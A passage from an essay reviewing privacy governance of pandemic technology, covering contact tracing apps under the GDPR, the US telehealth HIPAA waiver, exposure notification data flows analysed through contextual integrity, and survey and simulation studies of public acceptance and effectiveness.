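Sanfilippo followed up on two issues the study had left open. *Privacy governance not included* (2023), written with Apthorpe, Brehm and Shvartzshnaider, examines who governs the third-party plug-ins in universities' course platforms. *Student Privacy Activism* (2024), by Choksi, Ali and colleagues including Sanfilippo, gives more attention to students' own views. It analyses Reddit forums about higher education, privacy and particular campuses, and describes how students responded to intrusive surveillance during online assessment with organised protest and obfuscation.

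### Contact tracing apps under European and national law

Sanfilippo, Shvartzshnaider and Alex Rosenberger, then a recent Illinois master's graduate, studied contact tracing apps, which help find or warn people who were near an infected person. Rosenberger presented their poster in Salt Lake City on 1 November 2021, according to *ASIS&T Annual Meeting 2021* (2021), a note from Sanfilippo's research group, the Governance Lab on Sociotechnical Systems.

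*Digital Contact Tracing in the EU* (Rosenberger, Shvartzshnaider and Sanfilippo, 2021) is part of a wider study of contact-tracing apps around the world. According to its abstract, it explores the legal justifications for collecting data in Europe and users' rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and national laws. The abstract reports no findings and describes no particular conflict, though the title refers to "conflicting privacy governance".

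The GDPR requires a legal ground for using personal data, and consent is only one of several. In a post on a human rights blog, Tessier (2021) explains that health authorities could process health data from these apps on the ground that it was necessary in the public interest for public health. The choice of ground affects users' rights. Someone who has given consent can withdraw it and generally have the data erased, but the right to erasure has an exception for data that an authority needs for public health.

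Suppose a national law requires the health ministry to keep reports of infection for a fixed period, while the app asks users to tap "I agree" and lets them uninstall it whenever they like. A user who asks for their report to be deleted may reasonably think this withdraws their consent. The ministry may refuse, saying that the law requires it to keep the report and that it never relied on consent. A user of a very similar app in a neighbouring country might have the same request granted. In terms of contextual integrity, the subject, sender, recipient and information type could be the same in both countries, and only the transmission principle would differ.

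Some member states did introduce laws of this kind for their apps. Liberties, a European civil liberties organisation, catalogued them along with court rulings and regulators' decisions. Users could not always find out how the rules applied to them. In *One year under COVID-19 contact tracing apps*, Liberties reports that many governments published their data protection impact assessments, which describe an app's risks to users, only months after launch, and that some never published them.

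### When home, clinic and workplace overlap

Sanfilippo and Chang Liu wrote *Governing Privacy as Contexts Overlap during Crisis* (Sanfilippo and Liu, 2023), a chapter in a book on technology in the pandemic. According to its abstract, people adopted technology to support social distancing and automate services, but governance often lagged, especially on privacy. The crisis also exposed gaps and failures in "contextual privacy regulations", meaning rules written for a single domain such as health or education.

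The title's reference to overlapping contexts suggests why. An employee might speak to a therapist by video from a shared flat, on a laptop that their employer manages. US health privacy law binds the therapist, but not a flatmate who overhears or, in most cases, an employer that monitors the laptop. Each rule might work well enough in the setting legislators wrote it for and still leave the conversation poorly protected. Many other people did not face this problem because they continued to work in person in hospitals, shops, factories and warehouses. The abstract mentions both groups but does not compare their privacy.

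In a passage quoted on Sanfilippo and Liu's research group page, the authors describe governance as a combination of laws, norms, markets and technical design, which change at different speeds. Regulation tends to follow the path set by earlier regulation, while technology changes quickly, and this mismatch leaves gaps in governance.

Telehealth, or medical care at a distance, is an example of a government responding quickly to such a gap. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 restricts how health care providers handle patients' data. In March 2020 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in *OCR Announces Notification of Enforcement Discretion for Telehealth Remote Communications* that it would waive potential penalties for providers who treated patients in good faith through everyday apps such as FaceTime or Skype, even if the treatment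 did not concern COVID-19. HHS explained later that month that the waiver covered HIPAA's privacy, security and breach notification rules. The waiver did not apply to health care outside telehealth.

HHS removed the consequence for breaking the rule but left its other components in place, which in Crawford and Ostrom's grammar temporarily turned the rule into a norm. That was a sensible way to let a doctor see a housebound patient the same week, but it put the risk on the patient, whose consultation could now pass through a consumer service that had made no commitments under HIPAA. In their abstract, Sanfilippo and Liu acknowledge trade-offs between prioritising vulnerable people and settling for whatever technology is available, and add that sacrifices of privacy affect those same people. They also note that the "enforcement action" was limited to health care providers and excluded insurance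 companies, which matches the HHS waiver.

Health care does not perfectly fit the idea of lagging rules. The abstract describes changes in health technology and its governance as simultaneous, without clear cause and effect. HHS also handled the end of the emergency more carefully than most of the disaster apps' developers had. In a notice on the expiry of its pandemic measures, HHS (2023) gave telehealth providers a 90-day transition period, from 12 May to 9 August 2023, to comply with HIPAA again. The deadline applied to providers' future conduct and did not by itself require a consumer video service to delete anything it had kept from the previous three years.

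## Which emergency data flows are appropriate

The disaster study supports a more complete kind of emergency rule than the telehealth waiver. Sanfilippo and colleagues do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

1. People accept more sharing of personal data in an emergency than at other times.
2. They accept it only for particular recipients and purposes, such as rescuers looking for survivors.
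3. Their acceptance lapses when the emergency ends.
4. Rules for emergency data should therefore name the recipients, the conditions and an end date.

The researchers did not test any of the three premises directly. They relied on Luqman and Griss's expectation and the smart home survey for the premise that acceptance is greater in emergencies. They inferred the limits on that acceptance from written rules, app reviews and the theory of contextual integrity. Their tests measured how the apps behaved. If people do hold these limits, the apps overstepped them, but the tests cannot show that people hold them.

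The conclusion also does not follow from the premises alone. Frightened people may accept a harmful data flow, or refuse one that would protect their neighbours, so acceptance is only evidence of what is appropriate. Researchers surveyed people about specific data flows during the pandemic, which makes it possible to examine the argument more closely.

### How exposure notification works

The best-known pandemic data flow is exposure notification, which Apple and Google built into their phone operating systems in 2020. It warns people who have been near an infected person but does not record where they were. The steps below follow *Assessing the Governance of Digital Contact Tracing in Response to COVID-19* (Hutler, Blasimme and colleagues, 2022) and the more detailed account of Germany's Corona-Warn-App in *The Processing goes far beyond "the app"* (Rehak and Kühne, 2022).

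1. Each phone broadcasts a code over Bluetooth and changes it regularly. Phones nearby store the codes they receive.
2. The phone keeps the codes it has sent and received for 14 days.
3. A user who tests positive can choose to report it. Their phone then uploads the daily values from which it generated its own codes, but not the codes it received from other people.
4. Every other phone regularly downloads the infected users' data and checks for matches with the codes it has stored.
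5. If there is a match, the phone estimates the risk from the length and closeness of the contact and the stage of the other person's illness. It warns its owner if the risk is high enough.

In a decentralised contact-tracing app, each phone does the matching itself, so the server never receives a record of who met whom. France chose a centralised app, StopCovid, which sent users' contact data to a government server.

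Exposure notification involves three separate flows, each with its own five parameters:

| Flow | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Each user | Each user's phone | Phones nearby | Changing codes | Automatic while the app is running; deletion after 14 days |
| Upload | Infected user | That user's phone | The server's operator | Data that mark the user's codes as infectious | A positive test and the user's decision to report it |
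| Download | Infected user | The server | Every phone with the app | The same data | Only for checking for contacts and warning people |

Setting out the flows like this shows why "anonymous" is misleading. Only people who have tested positive upload anything, so Rehak and Kühne classify the upload as health data. The server's operator could also link an upload to a person through the phone's internet address. Rehak and Kühne recommend that one organisation remove the addresses and another run the server, with technical measures to stop either from logging uploads.

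Helen Nissenbaum had asked for this sort of scrutiny early on, in a talk on 19 June 2020 to the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, which advises the US government on health data. Her slides, *Understanding privacy through the lens of contextual integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2020), presented the disaster app study as an example of how to map data flows and compare them with norms, then turned to the Apple and Google design. Her co-authors on the disaster study did not sign the remarks, so this application to the pandemic was hers alone.

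Nissenbaum asked who could link a code to a phone, where the database was and who could analyse it. She also asked how positive tests were reported to the app, whose model was used to determine that two people had been close enough, and whether that model would learn from later infections. In her slides, she describes consent and anonymity as "neither necessary nor sufficient", though sometimes helpful. She gave more weight to whether the flow promoted health while minimising harm to individuals.

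Rehak and Kühne give a good reason not to rely on consent. The operator decides what the app does and then asks users to agree, so consent leaves the operator's power intact. Citizens also may not be able to consent freely when a government agency is asking. Rehak and Kühne would keep the app voluntary but have parliament define what it may do. Employers or event organisers might still demand to see the app before letting people in, so the law would also have to forbid that.

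### What people said they would accept

Utz, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Apps Against the Spread*, surveyed 1,003 people in Germany, 1,003 in the United States and 1,019 in China between June and August 2020. Each respondent read ten short descriptions of imaginary COVID-19 apps and rated how likely they were to use them. The researchers based the descriptions on contextual integrity and 43 real apps. They varied features such as each app's purpose, data, recipient and storage period, which let them estimate each feature's effect separately.

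Contact tracing was the most popular purpose in all three countries, but most ratings of a contact tracing app in Germany and the US were not favourable. The favourable share was 37% in Germany, 32% in the US and 80% in China. For an app that enforced quarantine, it was 27%, 25% and 72%. People therefore do not accept every use of their data in an emergency.

Ratings also depended on who would receive the data. Compared with app descriptions that named no recipient, those that named law enforcement had lower odds of a higher rating, by about 27% in Germany and 23% in the US, with no significant difference in China. Naming private companies lowered the odds in all three countries, by between 16% and 25%. Naming health authorities had no significant effect in any of the countries, possibly because respondents already assumed that these authorities would receive the data.

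These results support the premise that acceptance depends on recipients and purposes, but also show that norms differ between countries. Data that could identify the user made Germans and Americans less willing to use an app, but made Chinese respondents slightly more willing. About 60% of the Chinese sample already used a COVID-19 app, and local authorities in China had introduced mandatory health codes months earlier, so the Chinese answers may partly reflect what the government had already made normal. This is a problem for any method that begins from existing norms, which is why contextual integrity also involves judging whether a norm is legitimate.

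Storage limits had little influence on the ratings. A promise to delete the data when the coronavirus regulations ended raised the odds of a higher rating by about 9% in the US. In China, only a one-month limit had a significant effect, of about 8%. In Germany, storage time explained so little that the researchers dropped it from their model.

A later American survey asked about storage directly and found much stronger views on it. Feng, Stenger and Zhang (2024), in *Contextual Acceptance of COVID-19 Mitigation Mobile Apps in the United States*, questioned 674 people in February 2023, three months before the US ended its public health emergency. They combined three types of information (test results, vaccination records and exposure status from contact tracing), ten recipients and two purposes into 60 scenarios, and showed each respondent ten of them. For each scenario, respondents judged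 whether sharing the data was acceptable and then whether the recipient could keep it.

Respondents found sharing at least somewhat acceptable in 61.5% of cases. Of the three features the researchers varied, the recipient affected acceptance most. Acceptance was 82% for sharing with health care providers, 76% for airlines on international flights and 70% for employers. Sharing with non-essential shops was significantly less accepted than sharing with essential ones. Exposure status was the least accepted type of information, at 57.5%, although the difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for other factors.

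Only 11.6% of answers allowed the recipient to store the data indefinitely, while 44.7% allowed storage for a limited time and 43.7% rejected it altogether. Some people in the last group presumably objected to sharing the data at all. But among those who accepted storage, nearly four times as many wanted a time limit as did not.

The two surveys are compatible. People may believe that a recipient should delete their data and still give the storage period little weight when deciding whether to use an app with seven other features. If so, developers have little commercial reason to limit how long they store data, which strengthens the case for requiring a limit by law.

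The 2024 study gives weaker support to the idea that acceptance depends on purpose. Feng and colleagues list purpose among the factors that matter, but in their model it had no significant effect on its own. Respondents were only somewhat less willing to share exposure status when the purpose was to enter a place or use a service. The study compared public health only with purposes such as boarding a plane or entering a shop, not with advertising or policing, so it provides little evidence about the transfers criticised in the disaster study.

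The results also suggest that one end date will not suit every flow. Respondents accepted indefinite storage in 47% of answers about vaccination records held by health care providers. This makes sense because a doctor, unlike a restaurant, may need the record years later. A good rule would therefore base the end date on the recipient and the type of information.

Neither survey asked the same people the same questions before, during and after the emergency, so neither shows that acceptance rose at the start or lapsed at the end. The closest evidence comes from written comments to Feng and colleagues, in which a few respondents doubted that anyone still needed exposure data now that there were vaccines. If that view is common, acceptance may fade when better measures arrive rather than when a government declares the emergency over.

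### Temporary measures that become permanent

Vitak and Zimmer applied contextual integrity to the Apple and Google design in *More Than Just Privacy* (July 2020) and provisionally approved it. The design restricted who received data, avoided location data and matched users' expectations. They wrote that it sent nothing to central databases, which is not quite right, since infected users upload data to a server. The mistake does not undermine their main point, because the server cannot reconstruct who met whom.

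Vitak and Zimmer were more worried about what might follow, because temporary measures can become permanent. Many surveillance programmes that the US began after the attacks of 11 September 2001 were still running nearly two decades later. Even a carefully designed app might accustom people to health monitoring and make a more intrusive app easier to introduce. They therefore wanted transparency, accountability, deletion of data and limits on its use.

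The comparison with 2001 shows that governments sometimes keep emergency powers, but it is weak evidence about a system that collects so little. Other pandemic data provide closer examples. Feng and colleagues cite a 2020 news report that German police had used restaurants' COVID-19 data to fight crime. Australia made unauthorised use of data from its contact tracing app a serious offence, but Hutler and colleagues note that its national intelligence agency reportedly gained access to some of the data. A rule that names the permitted recipients clearly needs enforcement, and even then it is less safe than not collecting the data.

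Some governments wrote end dates into their rules. Italy's decree required the government to switch off its system by the end of 2020. France allowed data collection until six months after the emergency period, and Switzerland required deletion once the data were no longer useful for contact tracing. A calendar date is easy to check but may arrive while people are still falling ill, as Italy's did. A date tied to the emergency lets the government extend collection by extending the emergency. Usefulness is the most sensible test in principle, but someone other than the app's operator would have to judge it.

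### Whether privacy made the apps less useful

In *COVID-19 Apps Are Terrible* (2020), the American law professors Jane Bambauer and Brian Ray argue that the designers protected the wrong thing. They say public debate treated individual privacy as almost untouchable and ignored how a contagious disease changes the trade-offs. They point out that nearly every privacy law has an exemption for public health emergencies.

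Their main example is the University of Arizona's Covid Watch app, which used the Apple and Google system. It could warn someone only if the infected person had also installed the app, received a diagnosis and reported it. The app could not detect whether two people had met indoors or outdoors, or whether one had left their phone in another room. Users could not choose to add location data, because Apple and Google did not allow apps to combine it with the Bluetooth data.

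These weaknesses are real, but the evidence that more data would have changed the course of the pandemic is less convincing. Bambauer and Ray compare South Korea, which had about 500 cases per million people by late 2020, with the United States, which had more than 30,000. South Korea used phone locations, card payments and security cameras. But it also differed in many other ways, including how quickly it expanded testing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

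Their proposal is closer to Sanfilippo's than the title of their paper suggests. They would collect location as well as Bluetooth data, store it centrally, and encourage participation with cash payments or by letting shops require the app. But they would restrict access to a limited set of people, allow only public health uses and destroy the data after the crisis. They argue that these protections make completely free consent unnecessary, and that such consent would not be enough without them. Nissenbaum had said much the same about consent five months earlier. The disagreement is mostly about how much information the emergency justifies collecting, which the three premises do not determine.

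A simulation suggests that giving people some privacy need not make contact tracing much less effective. Benthall, Hatna and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy and contact tracing efficacy*, distinguished contacts within a close social group from more distant ones, which people are more likely to want to hide, such as a therapist or a secret partner. In about 80,000 runs of the model, the total number of contacts traced mattered far more than which ones they were, even though distant contacts carry a disease into new groups. Once the system traced about half of all contacts, the type made essentially no difference.

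That condition is hard for an app to meet because both people need to have it. If users are spread evenly through the population, tracing half of all contacts takes roughly 70% adoption. The model also assumes perfect tests and a simple social network. Most importantly, the main benefit of the trade depends on better privacy persuading more people to install an app, which the researchers did not study.

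Hutler and colleagues compared digital contact tracing in nine countries and found two ways of governing it. Australia, France, Italy and Switzerland followed a data protection model, with voluntary apps and strict limits on data collection. Ghana, Israel, South Africa and South Korea followed an emergency response model, in which the government took location data from phone networks without users' consent. The United States had no national system and fitted neither model.

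Hutler and colleagues consider both models flawed. Under the data protection model, too few people used the apps, and the constant emphasis on privacy may even have made the apps seem dangerous. Under the emergency response model, officials got more data, but oversight was weak. Israel used its domestic security agency to track phones, and its Supreme Court twice required the government to seek legislation. Hutler and colleagues want governments to explain the public benefit of tracing and to accept independent oversight.

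*The Paradox of Digitalisation in the Case of the COVID-19 Apps* (2025), a chapter in a book on human rights, examines why so many people refused the apps even though they routinely download others that also raise legal problems, and most people accepted vaccines, which were also voluntary. The reasons it gives include privacy fears, but also poor communication, distrust and doubt that the apps worked. People may have been willing to give up some privacy, but not for apps they thought were useless.

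The chapter calls the apps a complete failure in Western states, which is too strong. Hutler and colleagues cite research suggesting that contact tracing apps reduced transmission where many people used them. But the chapter's point about usefulness is persuasive, and it adds to the disaster study's argument. Whether people accept an emergency flow probably depends on whether they believe it will help, as well as on who receives the data and for how long. Governments should therefore publish evidence of whether an app works, and stop collecting data if it does not.

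### When norms conflict

The complaint that privacy obstructed public health applies better to privacy as secrecy or personal control, a view Nissenbaum rejects, than to contextual integrity. Under contextual integrity, public health is itself a setting with norms about information, and some of them permit quite intrusive flows. Vitak and Zimmer describe how health workers traced contacts during Ebola and HIV outbreaks by identifying people, notifying them and following up. When a patient gives a health worker a contact's name for this purpose, the flow may be entirely appropriate, because the theory does not require anonymity.

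Under the theory, only some parts of South Korea's system are also defensible. Health officials who used a patient's movements to find contacts were pursuing an established public health purpose. For several months, however, the government also published infected people's movements, without names but in a way that still let others identify some of them. Anyone could see this information, including neighbours and employers who had no role in tracing. Bambauer and Ray also reject this practice and consider it unnecessary for an effective response.

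Contextual integrity is less helpful when two sets of norms apply to one flow. A contact tracing app is part of public health, where officials may learn who met whom, but it runs on a private phone, which many people think the government should not track. An analyst using the theory weighs interests, values and the purposes of the setting, but the theory has no threshold for how many infections must be prevented to justify giving officials a month of location data. In 2020, nobody could reliably predict that number either. Vitak and Zimmer could therefore approve of the same restrictions that Bambauer and Ray blamed for making the apps useless, without either pair misunderstanding the facts.

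During the pandemic, Apple and Google often decided which data flows were appropriate. They blocked an update to the UK's app that would have compared users' records of places they had visited with a list of likely infection hotspots. The companies may have been right about the privacy risk, but British voters could not have removed them for a bad decision. France built its own system partly because its government thought such decisions belonged to the state.

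Bambauer and Ray suggest that Congress pass disease surveillance laws in advance, to take effect only when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention officially recognises an epidemic. This seems a good way to apply the disaster study's conclusion, because legislators could debate recipients, conditions and end dates before an emergency made objections look like obstacles. During the pandemic, members of Congress introduced four bills to protect users of contact tracing apps, but according to Hutler and colleagues, neither chamber had passed any of them by November 2022.
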